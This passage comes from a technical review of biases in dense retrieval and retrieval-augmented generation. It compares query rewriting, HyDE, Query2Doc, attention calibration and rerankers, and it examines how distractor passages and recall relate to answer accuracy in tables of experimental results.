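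The share of synthetic data is a weaker explanation, because Zhang and colleagues used a larger share than Ralev and colleagues without lowering accuracy on Natural Questions. The amount can still matter within one method. Li, Li and colleagues got their best results with about 0.7 generated negatives per positive passage, and adding more lowered the score.

The kind of edit and how the loss uses it may matter more. EADPR ranks a passage with its evidence removed above unrelated passages, so topic still matters. In the work on edited questions, each added question had its own correct passage, and the loss that pushed questions apart had a small weight. Ralev and colleagues used their edited sentences only as negatives.

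Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same encoder on Natural Questions with either EADPR's edited passages or Ralev and colleagues' edited sentences, matching the share of synthetic data at several levels. They should keep the number of ordinary examples constant and test each version on both Natural Questions and BEIR. If both kinds of edit lowered scores only on BEIR, the earlier studies probably missed the loss because of their choice of test sets. If only Ralev and colleagues' sentences lowered scores, and did so on both tests, the kind of edit would be the likely cause. A loss that grew steadily with the share of synthetic data would point to the amount as the cause.

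Training another version of the encoder, with paraphrases as the positives for the edited sentences, would test the geometric argument. If general retrieval recovered and the encoder still separated the edited sentences equally well, the original drop in retrieval performance would have come from the training examples rather than from a limit of single vectors.

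## Rewriting the question or reranking the results

The methods described so far change how the retriever is trained. Retraining takes a lot of computation, since it usually means encoding the whole collection again, and users of a commercial embedding model may not be able to do it. They can instead change the question before the search or rerank the passages afterwards. Developers with access to the model can also adjust how it computes passage vectors without retraining it.

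### Five ways to change the question

Many systems already use a language model to reword questions before searching. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this also weakens retrievers' preferences for short passages, exact names, early evidence and repeated names. They tried five methods on six retrievers, with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the language model.

In plain rewriting, the model rephrases the question. For example, "When was The Private Life of Helen of Troy published?" becomes a question about the book's publication date. In HyDE, the model writes a short passage that answers the question, and the system searches with this pseudo-document instead of the question. Query2Doc joins the pseudo-document to the original question. The pseudo-document doesn't have to be correct, because the system uses it only to find real passages that resemble it.

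The other two methods are versions of HyDE and Query2Doc in which the model first trains on the Wikipedia article that the test passages came from. In a real search, nobody knows in advance which article contains the answer, so these versions mainly show what a better-informed model could achieve.

The table gives the average absolute t-statistic across all 24 combinations of retriever and cue, and the number of combinations with a statistically significant preference.

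| Method | Mean absolute *t* | Significant | Reduction in *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 21 | |
| Plain rewriting | 4.02 | 13 | 54% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 20% |
| HyDE, trained on the article | 6.78 | 19 | 22% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 30% |
| Query2Doc, trained on the article | 6.07 | 17 | 30% |

Plain rewriting had the largest effect overall. Results were similar with a smaller Qwen3 model. Brevity remained the strongest cue, although its average fell from 15.57 to 6.62 with plain rewriting and to 11.10 with HyDE. The preference for exact names fell by 39% on average across the methods. For repeated names, plain rewriting lowered the average from 5.17 to 2.37, but HyDE and Query2Doc barely changed it (4.86 and 4.99). The researchers suggest this is because generated passages tend to repeat words from the question. Query2Doc worked best for early evidence, lowering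 the average from 5.28 to 2.81, while HyDE raised it slightly to 5.39.

The effects of the pseudo-document methods also varied widely between retrievers. Query2Doc lowered Dragon+'s average over the four cues from 9.73 to 4.01, but raised COCO-DR's from 4.09 to 7.89.

### Failure when the cues are combined

The researchers then tested retrievers on 250 pairs, each containing a short foil without the answer and an evidence passage surrounded by unrelated text. The table gives the share of pairs in which each of three retrievers ranked the evidence passage higher.

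| Method | RetroMAE | Contriever-MSMARCO | COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Plain rewriting | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| HyDE, trained on the article | 2.8% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Query2Doc | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| Query2Doc, trained on the article | 3.2% | 3.6% | 19.2% |

Plain rewriting, which worked best on the separate cues, made almost no difference here. The pseudo-documents helped COCO-DR considerably, but even in its best result it ranked the foil higher in 74% of pairs.

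COCO-DR improved most on this test even though HyDE and Query2Doc had nearly doubled its average *t* on the separate cues. This may be because the averages use absolute values, which don't show the direction of a preference. If a long pseudo-document made COCO-DR prefer long passages, its absolute *t* for brevity could rise while the short foil lost its advantage. The signed values would settle this, but the paper reports only absolute ones.

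### How *t* can fall while the preference stays the same

Goyal and colleagues think that plain rewriting lowers the t-statistic mainly by making the score differences more variable, which increases the denominator of *t*. Suppose that the passage with the cue scores 0.05 higher on average over 200 pairs, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.08. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation but leaves the mean unchanged, *t* halves:

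$$\frac{0.05}{0.08/\sqrt{200}}=8.84\qquad\qquad\frac{0.05}{0.16/\sqrt{200}}=4.42$$

This is close to the drop that the researchers observed. The cue still adds 0.05 to the score on average, but less consistently. If the differences are normally distributed, the retriever now scores the passage with the cue higher in about 62% of pairs instead of 73%. Some of this decrease comes from random variation, which can just as easily push a good passage down the ranking.

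To support this explanation, the researchers measured how strongly retrieval scores correlated with passage length, word overlap with the question, the position of the answer and the repetition of question words. The table gives the average strength of each correlation for the original questions and the percentage change under each method. A negative change means a weaker correlation.

| Method | Length | Word overlap | Position | Repetition |
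|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Plain rewriting | −10% | +7% | +373% | +112% |
| HyDE | −56% | −20% | +2% | +59% |
| HyDE, trained on the article | −49% | −19% | −54% | +9% |
| Query2Doc | −48% | −36% | +55% | +13% |
| Query2Doc, trained on the article | −53% | −32% | −23% | +21% |

After plain rewriting, scores followed position and repetition more closely, although the t-statistics for both cues fell. The pseudo-document methods weakened the link between scores and both length and word overlap, which may be why they did better on the combined test. No method weakened the link with repetition.

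The evidence for the variance explanation is indirect because the paper does not report the means and standard deviations of the score differences. The correlations also appear to pool passages for different questions, so they can reflect differences between questions as well as the effect of a cue. The large percentage change for position is relative to an initial correlation of only 0.11.

Changes to names could explain some of the extra variation. Plain rewriting lengthened questions by only one word on average, but it left the key names intact in 72.5% of cases. A changed name may no longer match the passage built to contain the original name exactly. This would lower the measured preference for exact names, but it could make searches for little-known people worse.

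### Pseudo-documents and what the model already knows

A pseudo-document can also steer the search toward the wrong documents. When asked where Cesare Mori was born, Goyal and colleagues' model wrote about the death of a different person, Cesare Borgia.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied how much these methods depend on the model's existing knowledge. They used HyDE and Query2Doc to retrieve evidence for fact-checking, and separated out the claims for which the generated text contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. With HyDE and GPT-4o-mini, these made up 83.5% of the claims in FEVER. Recall@5 was 40.0% for these claims and 23.4% for the rest. Without generated text, Contriever's recall@5 was 26.8% over all claims.

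HyDE may therefore worsen retrieval when the model doesn't know the answer. But the comparison with Contriever is not exact, because claims the model knows little about may be harder for any retriever. Abe (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, reports that expansion can make retrieval substantially worse when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or the question is ambiguous.

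Pseudo-documents could also strengthen search-by-answer bias, the tendency to favour passages that mention the expected answer, because they add the language model's guess to the search. If the guess is wrong or out of date, passages that repeat it may rank higher. None of these experiments tested this directly.

### Cues fixed in the passage vector

Goyal and colleagues separate biases that arise when the retriever compares the question with the passage from biases already present in the passage vector. They put exact name matching in the first group, so rewording the question can help. They put position bias in the second group and think fixing it probably requires changing the retriever.

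Rewording the question changes only the question's vector. If the passage encoder leaves a fact at the end of a document almost entirely out of the passage vector, rewording the question can't restore it. But the wording does determine how much any difference between two passage vectors affects their scores. The two groups therefore overlap, and Query2Doc's large effect on the position test is hard to reconcile with a strict division between them.

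Developers can also change the passage vector without retraining. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) divide the document into blocks and give each block equal attention when computing the vector. This corrects the excess attention that the token representing the whole document gives to the opening.

*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* describes a milder version, which preserves the token's attention to itself and moves the rest halfway towards an equal split between blocks. If the token gives 40% of its attention to itself and 36%, 16% and 8% to three blocks, an equal split would give each block 20%, while the milder version gives them 28%, 18% and 14%.

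On documents of 500 to 1,024 words, the halfway setting lowered bge-m3's nDCG@10 for evidence near the beginning from 88.8 to 86.6 and raised it for evidence near the end from 71.9 to 75.5. Full equality brought both scores to about 77, so the loss at the beginning was larger than the gain at the end. In the longest PosIR documents, the halfway setting reduced the position sensitivity index from 0.36 to 0.22 for bge-m3 and from 0.62 to 0.50 for gte-multilingual-base. Overall retrieval on PosIR improved slightly for both models, and results on NanoBEIR barely changed. The adjustment happens while the system builds its index, so it does not slow down searches.

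Retraining may still reduce position sensitivity more than adjusting attention does. Yu and colleagues reduced it by 56% to 87% by training on evenly distributed evidence, while the attention adjustment reduced it by at most 43% on PosIR, though the models and tests differed.

### What ordinary rerankers can correct

Cross-encoders do not use a precomputed passage vector, which seems to remove most of the position bias. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), bge-m3's nDCG@10 fell from 88.6 for evidence near the beginning of a document to 80.4 for evidence near the end. A reranker from the same family scored 95.2 and 94.7, respectively, on a subset of the questions.

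Reranking can also compensate for unusual wording. *Out of Style* (2025) reports that a cross-encoder improved retrieval by 16.6% on reworded questions and 7.4% on the originals. The final answers improved less, by 8.5% and 1.8%.

Rerankers also rely on surface cues. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested six rerankers in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* and measured how often the top passage was correct. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o scored 85% and BM25 46%. On DRUID, a set of fact-checking claims with evidence from the web, the best rerankers scored 73% and BM25 66%. All six matched BM25's ranking on DRUID more often than they matched the human labels. They made most of their mistakes when a wrong passage shared more words with the claim than the correct one did. A prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score on DRUID to 83%, so some of its errors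 came from the original prompt.

### Training a reranker on misleading questions

Word matching is especially risky when the question itself contains a mistake, because the mistaken words can attract passages that repeat it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trained a reranker for this problem as part of a system called CoRM-RAG. A language model altered Natural Questions in three ways, without changing the correct answer:

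| Alteration | Original question | Example of the change |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | The question calls it Michelangelo's portrait |
| Mistaken belief | Who is the CEO of Apple? | The question assumes that Steve Jobs still runs Apple |
| Irrelevant sentence | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | A sentence about the eyes of the mantis shrimp follows |

The researchers made five altered versions of each of about 10,000 questions. They used Contriever to retrieve passages for both the original and the altered questions. A larger language model, the teacher, then tried to answer every altered version with each passage. A passage's score is the share of versions that the teacher answered correctly:

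$$s(d)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(\tilde q_k,d)=y\big]$$

Here *d* is the passage, *q̃*ₖ is an altered question, *y* is the correct answer and *K* is 5. A passage that leads to the right answer for three of the five altered questions scores 0.6. A passage that only mentions Leonardo may score lower than one that clearly states that he painted the *Mona Lisa*.

This score also credits a passage for answers that the teacher could have produced without it. Subtracting the teacher's accuracy without any passage would give a better estimate of what the passage adds, but the method does not do this.

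The reranker is a cross-encoder that learns to predict these scores, so the teacher isn't needed during a search. Each training example pairs an altered question with one passage that scored above 0, retrieved with the original question, and ten that scored 0, retrieved with the altered question. The loss has two terms, which train the reranker to rank the useful passage first and to predict each passage's score.

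With only one passage above 0, the ranking term has the same target whether that passage scores 0.2 or 1, so the size of the score can affect training only through the second term. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the ranking term as sensitive to how well each passage withstands the alterations.

### Answer accuracy

For the main test, GPT-4o altered the 3,610 Natural Questions test questions, applying each of the three kinds of alteration to a third of them. Each reranker reordered Contriever's top 100 passages, and Qwen3-8B was the reader. The table gives the share of correct answers. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

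| Method | Natural Questions | Altered questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32.4% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| Contriever | 45.8% | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO | 46.1% | 40.9% | 35.5% |
| Cross-encoder trained on altered questions | 54.3% | 48.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5% | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Self-RAG | 49.6% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| CalibRAG | 51.8% | 48.0% | 46.2% |
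| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 47.0% |

Self-RAG has the language model assess the retrieved passages, and CalibRAG aims to make the model's confidence more accurate. CoRM-RAG did best on the altered questions, scoring only 1.3 points lower than on the original ones. GPT-4o and the cross-encoder trained on altered questions did slightly better than CoRM-RAG on the originals. CoRM-RAG was much faster than GPT-4o, taking about 0.2 seconds per question instead of 20.

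Much of the improvement may not come from handling misleading questions better. CoRM-RAG scored 11.7 points higher than the MS MARCO cross-encoder on the altered questions, but it also scored 7.8 points higher on the originals. Both rerankers trained on altered questions had the advantage of training on Natural Questions, the dataset used in the test. A cross-encoder trained on the same questions without the alterations would show how much the false premises and other changes contributed.

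The reranker also helped other readers, though not always as much. With GPT-4o as the reader, accuracy on the altered questions was 53.2%, compared with 46.9% for the ordinary cross-encoder. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 42.8%, but this was still 6.7 points lower than on the original questions. The very small loss in the main test may therefore be partly due to using a reader from the same family as the teacher.

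### Leaving out one kind of alteration

The researchers also trained versions of the reranker without one kind of altered question, keeping the amount of training data the same. Leaving out questions with false premises lowered accuracy on such questions from 50.2% to 45.4%, but hardly affected accuracy on questions with irrelevant sentences. Leaving out questions with mistaken beliefs lowered accuracy on those questions from 53.5% to 45.2%. The reranker therefore seems to learn about particular kinds of misleading question, and may not handle kinds missing from its training data.

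These cues are in the question, not the passages. The researchers did not test the reranker on pairs of passages that differ in features such as length or the position of the evidence, so its results provide little evidence about its preferences for those features.

### Passages the reranker never receives

A reranker can only reorder the passages the retriever finds. For 882 of the 3,610 altered questions, or 24%, none of Contriever's top 100 passages contained the answer. For the other 2,728, CoRM-RAG put a passage with the answer first 48.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the ordinary cross-encoder. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raised CoRM-RAG's answer accuracy by 8.7 points, so useful passages were often below Contriever's top 10.

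The system can also decline to answer when no passage has a high enough predicted score. When it answered only the half of the altered questions with the highest scores, 78.0% of its answers were correct. Its overall accuracy was 52.6%, so it would have answered about 27% of the other half correctly.

Finding the missing passages requires another search. *FVA-RAG* (2025) describes a system that writes new queries to find evidence against the question's premise. For a question that assumes shark cartilage stops tumours, the system could search for trials in which the cartilage failed.

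## Whether better retrieval gives better answers

Retrieving the evidence passage more often does not guarantee more correct answers. A reader may be able to answer without the passage, or may fail to extract the answer even when the passage states it plainly. Most of the experiments described so far measured only scores or rankings. A few tested the effect on answers, either by changing the retriever while keeping the reader fixed or by choosing which passage the reader received.

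### Answer scores after retraining the retriever

Song and colleagues paired EADPR, which trains on passages with the evidence removed, with DPR's own span-copying reader and with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). FiD encodes each passage separately and then writes an answer based on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also used a FiD reader to test the version of DPR they had trained to tell edited questions apart.

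The table gives retrieval and answer scores before and after each kind of training. For the edited questions, the starting point is ordinary DPR with BERT-base.

| Training and test | Reader | Passages read | Recall@k | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EADPR, Natural Questions | DPR's | 5 | 58.1% → 61.6% | 31.8% → 34.3% |
| EADPR, Natural Questions | DPR's | 20 | 74.8% → 76.8% | 36.9% → 38.9% |
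| EADPR, Natural Questions | DPR's | 100 | 84.1% → 85.9% | 37.5% → 39.1% |
| EADPR, Natural Questions | FiD | 5 | 58.1% → 61.6% | 32.0% → 34.3% |
| EADPR, Natural Questions | FiD | 20 | 74.8% → 76.8% | 39.1% → 41.5% |
| EADPR, Natural Questions | FiD | 100 | 84.1% → 85.9% | 43.8% → 44.9% |
| EADPR with mined negatives, Natural Questions | FiD | 20 | 81.4% → 82.6% | 43.1% → 44.3% |
| Loss on question pairs, AmbigQA set | FiD | 1 | 28.5% → 29.5% | 14.0% → 16.6% |
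| Loss on question pairs, AmbigQA set | FiD | 5 | 50.0% → 52.3% | 19.7% → 21.8% |
| Loss on question pairs, AmbigQA set | FiD | 20 | 65.6% → 66.4% | 21.9% → 22.8% |
| Loss on question pairs, GPT set | FiD | 1 | 31.5% → 32.8% | 17.6% → 19.5% |
| Loss on question pairs, GPT set | FiD | 5 | 57.3% → 58.7% | 25.8% → 26.7% |
| Loss on question pairs, GPT set | FiD | 20 | 73.2% → 74.4% | 29.3% → 31.1% |

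Both scores rose in every row while the reader stayed the same, so the better passages must explain the extra correct answers. The gains are small, with EADPR raising exact match by 1.0 to 2.4 points, or about 37 to 88 of the 3,610 test questions.

The gain was larger on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. Song and colleagues built EADPR into a multi-hop retriever, which uses the first passage it finds to search for the next. The share of questions with all supporting passages in the top 20 rose from 65.7% to 71.8%. The reader's answer F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 61.0 to 66.1. A mistake in the first search can spoil the second, which may be why better training helped more here. The reader received 20 passages, compared with 100 in earlier work with this retriever. The retrieval gain shrank as the number of passages grew, from 10.8 points for the top two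 to 6.1 for the top 20, so a reader with 100 passages might have gained less.

Answer scores also help check the answer-awareness rate, which measures how often a retriever scores the original passage above its edited copy. EADPR raised this rate by about ten points but raised exact match on Natural Questions by far less. This fits the researchers' warning that the rate does not track downstream performance well, so it is of limited use for choosing a retriever.

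### How recall turns into answers

Let *R* be the share of questions for which a retrieved passage contains the answer string, *c* the share of those that the reader answers correctly, and *u* the share of the remaining questions that it answers correctly anyway. Then

$$\text{exact match}=Rc+(1-R)u$$

If a new retriever changes only *R*, exact match changes by (*c* − *u*) times the gain in recall, so it cannot rise more than recall does. But in several rows of the table exact match rose more than recall, so the reader must also have done better on questions that already had a matching passage, or on questions with none.

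The two effects can be separated for DPR's reader because it can only copy text from the retrieved passages, so *u* is essentially zero and *c* is exact match divided by recall.

| Passages read | *c* with DPR | *c* with EADPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 44.5% | 45.5% |

With 20 passages, the higher recall accounts for about 1.0 point of the 2.0-point gain in exact match, and the rise in *c* accounts for the rest. Recall@20 doesn't measure the rise in *c*, because a question counts as solved once any passage contains the answer string. EADPR may have raised *c* by replacing a passage that matched by chance with real evidence, adding a second evidence passage or removing a distractor.

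The table also shows that the reader makes less use of answers ranked lower. When ordinary DPR returned 100 passages instead of 20, recall rose by 9.3 points, but exact match rose by only 0.6 with DPR's reader. It rose by 4.7 with FiD, which combines the passages. The same improvement in recall can therefore raise exact match several times as much with one reader as with another.

### Edited questions that remain hard with the answer in reach

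On the edited questions, the advantage in final answers is much smaller than the advantage in retrieval. The table compares BM25 with ordinary DPR, each with the same FiD reader and 20 passages.

| Questions | Recall@20, BM25 | Recall@20, DPR | Exact match, BM25 | Exact match, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions test set | 64.5% | 81.2% | 37.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT set | 61.7% | 73.2% | 25.8% | 29.3% |
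| AmbigQA set | 48.8% | 65.6% | 18.1% | 21.9% |

DPR leads in recall by about 17 points on both Natural Questions and the AmbigQA set. This lead raises exact match by 11.8 points on Natural Questions but by only 3.8 on the AmbigQA set. Even the best retriever on the GPT set, with a Recall@20 of 74.4%, led to an exact match of just 31.1%.

Scoring explains part of this. The edited questions have fewer accepted answers, and those in the AmbigQA set are longer, averaging 2.6 words compared with 2.2, so an exact match is harder. The reader model may also contribute. It was trained on the original questions, and may repeat the answer it learned for the original when only a word has changed. A passage that names both of the *Titanic*'s ports counts as a retrieval success for either version of the question, but the reader still has to choose the right port. Counting how often it gave the original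 question's answer to the edited question would show how common this mistake is.

Two retrievers can rank differently on recall and on exact match. On the AmbigQA set, DPR trained on edited questions without the new loss had a Recall@20 of 62.7% and an exact match of 23.1%. With the new loss, recall was 66.4% and exact match 22.8%. The difference in exact match is about three questions out of 1,050, too small to show that the weaker retriever gives better answers. But with the new loss, about 39 more questions had a passage containing the answer string, and the reader still did not answer more questions correctly. When the reader received only one passage, exact match was higher with the new loss, at 16.6% against 13.5%.

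In these experiments, a larger gain in recall did not always come with a larger gain in answer accuracy. With one passage on the AmbigQA set, the new loss raised Recall@1 by 1.0 point and exact match by 2.6 points with BERT-base. With BERT-large, it raised Recall@1 by 3.3 points but exact match by only 1.8.

### Giving GPT-4o a chosen passage

Another approach is to skip the search and give the answering model a chosen passage. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz and colleagues did this with the 250 questions from their combined test, which paired a short foil with an evidence passage surrounded by unrelated sentences. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the foil, the evidence passage, the foil with a false answer added, or no passage. GPT-4o also judged whether the answers were correct.

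| Passage given | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence passage | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| None | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil without an answer | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Foil with a false answer | 32.0% | 30.8% |

The foil without an answer did little direct harm to GPT-4o, which answered only five fewer questions correctly than with no passage. GPT-4o-mini answered 20 fewer correctly. Some of these losses were abstentions, in which the model replied that the document did not provide the information. Retrieving the foil does more harm by taking the place of the evidence. Accuracy with the foil was lower than with the evidence passage by 30.8 points for GPT-4o and 44.0 points for GPT-4o-mini.

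The false answer was much more damaging. GPT-4o initially answered more questions correctly than the smaller model, but did no better when given a false statement. Since retrievers also almost always ranked these passages higher, a page with a false claim could be retrieved and then lead the reader model to a wrong answer.

Both models did well with the evidence passage, so the unrelated text that probably lowered its retrieval score did not make it much harder for them to read.

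The effect would probably be smaller in a working system. Such foils are rare, and the reader usually receives several passages, so it can still get the evidence when a foil ranks first.

The gain from better retrieval depends partly on what the reader has memorized. Without a passage, GPT-4o still answered nearly two thirds of the questions. If retrieval returned the evidence instead of the foil for an extra 2% of questions, accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points for GPT-4o and about 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have probably memorized more of these Wikipedia facts, so they would gain less. The gain should be larger for questions about obscure or recent facts, because the reader is less likely to have memorized them.

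### Measuring how distracting a passage is

GPT-4o's results suggest that passages without the evidence differ widely in how much harm they do. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this directly. They gave a language model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

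$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage counted as irrelevant only if it lacked the answer string and a separate model judged that the answer did not follow from it. The researchers called passages hard distractors if their effect was above 0.8 and weak distractors if it was below 0.2.

Some of the passages came from Wikipedia searches, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", the right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One passage Claude wrote mentions a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but says this is incorrect. Given this passage and one with the right answer, the small model Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the misleading passage was replaced with one about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

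The researchers then tested seven models on Natural Questions. Each model received the evidence passage either alone, with a weak distractor, or with a hard one. The table shows accuracy with the evidence alone and how many points it fell with each kind of distractor.

| Reader | Evidence only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
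| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points even though the evidence was next to it. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell the least, but not by much less than the 8-billion-parameter model's. The same passages tended to distract the different models, so a retriever that avoided such passages for one model would probably help others.

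Of the written passages, those that tentatively suggested a wrong answer were the most distracting, and those that only discussed a related topic were the least. This fits the GPT-4o test, where the foil without an answer did little harm and the false answer did a lot. A retriever's bias toward short passages or repeated names is therefore most harmful when the passages it ranks highly also contain a plausible wrong answer.

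The measure can make a harmless passage look distracting, because a model that learned the answer in training may give it despite the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this affects all the passages for a question about equally, so they use the measure to rank passages for the same question. But their fixed thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 compare passages across questions. The clear drop in accuracy with hard distractors is better evidence that the measure works.

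### Stronger retrievers and stronger distractors

An irrelevant passage that a retriever ranks highly may also mislead the reader model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were more distracting near the top of a ranking than further down, and that reranking with a cross-encoder made those in the top positions even more distracting. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied this on 500 questions from each of three datasets and found that, with dense retrieval, more than 60% of the questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten.

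They say stronger retrieval can both help and hurt, because it brings in more evidence and more harmful distractors. In their results, the benefit of the extra evidence far outweighed the harm from the distractors. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B with the top five passages from each of four retrieval systems, with the passages arranged in three different orders. BGE is a dense retriever.

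| Retrieval | Ranked order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| BM25, reranked | 59.3% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| BGE | 68.0% | 69.0% | 68.4% |
| BGE, reranked | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% |

Replacing BM25 with BGE raised accuracy by about 17 points in every order. Reranking added 8 or 9 points to BM25 but 0.5 to 2.6 points to BGE. The paper goes further than its evidence in concluding that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy on more than 60% of the questions, since a model can still answer a question correctly when the top ten passages include a hard distractor.

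The order of the retrieved passages may also affect the answer. Language models often give more weight to passages at the beginning or end of their input, which is separate from a retriever's bias toward evidence early in a document. When Cuconasu and colleagues varied the position of one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% when the passage came second to 82.7% when it came last. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and by more when it came last than when it was in the middle.

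With passages from a real search, no order was significantly better than a random one. Retrievers tend to rank both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top, so putting the top-ranked passages where they most affect the reader's answer increases the influence of both. Often several of the top passages are relevant, so the position of any one of them matters less. This duplication also limits the benefit of a better retriever, because when three of five passages already contain the answer, a fourth will seldom change the reader's output.

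### Training the reader to ignore distractors

Developers can also train the reader to answer correctly despite bad passages, without changing the retriever. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. One training set used the top five passages from a search, another used the top five after reranking, and a third used mostly highly distracting passages. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on other questions from the same dataset.

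| Passages in training | Relevant passage present | No relevant passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Retrieved | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Reranked | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Highly distracting | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Training the reader model on highly distracting passages helped most when no relevant passage was present, probably because the model learned to rely on its stored knowledge instead of a misleading passage. The training slightly lowered accuracy when a relevant passage was present. It may also make the model too likely to ignore passages that contradict its stored knowledge, which would be a problem when facts have changed.

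The overall gain over the reranked training set was 2.4 points, similar to EADPR's largest exact-match gain on Natural Questions. However, a third of the test cases contained the same kind of hard distractors as the training data, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

### How well retrieval measures predict answers

Researchers often use Recall@k or a similar measure to choose a retriever because running the reader with every candidate retriever takes much more computation. In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) tested how closely such measures follow answer quality. Their main reader, a FiD model with about 60 million parameters, received 50 passages per question.

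They compared four ways to decide whether a passage is relevant. The first checks whether it contains the answer string. The second uses human labels from KILT, a collection of tasks that draw on Wikipedia, and the third asks the language model Mistral 7B. The fourth is their own method, eRAG, which gives the reader one passage at a time and scores the resulting answer:

$$\text{label}(d)=\text{score}\big(\text{reader}(q,\{d\}),\,y\big)$$

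Here *d* is the passage, *q* is the question and *y* is the correct answer. The table gives the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the quality of the final answer and whether at least one of the 50 passages Contriever retrieved is relevant.

| How passages are labelled | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer string | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.401 | – |
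| Human labels from KILT | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.163 | 0.038 |
| Mistral 7B's judgment | 0.000 | 0.039 | −0.042 | −0.017 |
| eRAG | 0.488 | 0.408 | 0.631 | 0.299 |

The first row shows Recall@50. Recall and answer correctness are both yes-or-no values, so Kendall's tau equals the ordinary correlation coefficient, and recall accounts for only about 10% of the variation in correct answers on Natural Questions. Rank-sensitive measures did not correlate much better with correct answers. Mean reciprocal rank, calculated using answer-string labels, had a correlation of 0.301.

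The human labels did surprisingly poorly, probably because they apply to whole articles. Salemi and Zamani counted every passage from a labelled article as relevant, so some distractors were treated as evidence. Mistral 7B is also a weak judge by current standards, and newer models may do better.

Part of eRAG's advantage comes from how it scores passages. If the reader can answer a question without a passage, it may give the same answer with any passage, so eRAG scores every passage as relevant and the final answer is also correct. Subtracting the reader's score without a passage would help correct for this, as it would for CoRM-RAG's passage scores.

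All these correlations compare different questions under the same retriever, so they do not directly show whether a retriever with higher recall gives better answers on average. Some questions are hard to answer even with the evidence, which weakens the correlation but does not affect the choice between two retrievers. Cuconasu and colleagues' results show that a large improvement in retrieval can lead to many more correct answers. The results on the edited questions show that a difference of a few points in recall poorly predicts which retriever will give better answers.

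### Answer strings without evidence, and longer prompts

Checking whether a passage contains the answer string is a crude test of relevance because short answers turn up by chance. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) gives the examples "South", "5,000" and "VH1", which can appear in many unrelated passages. A retriever that returns more of these accidental matches gains recall without helping the reader model. To avoid this, Muthyam counted a passage as correct only if it came from the paragraph on which the SQuAD question was based.

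Muthyam tested a small dense retriever with the reader FLAN-T5-base on 500 questions, varying how many passages the reader received. The table's figures are averages over several passage lengths.

| Passages | Correct paragraph found | Answer string in the prompt | Exact match | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 341 |
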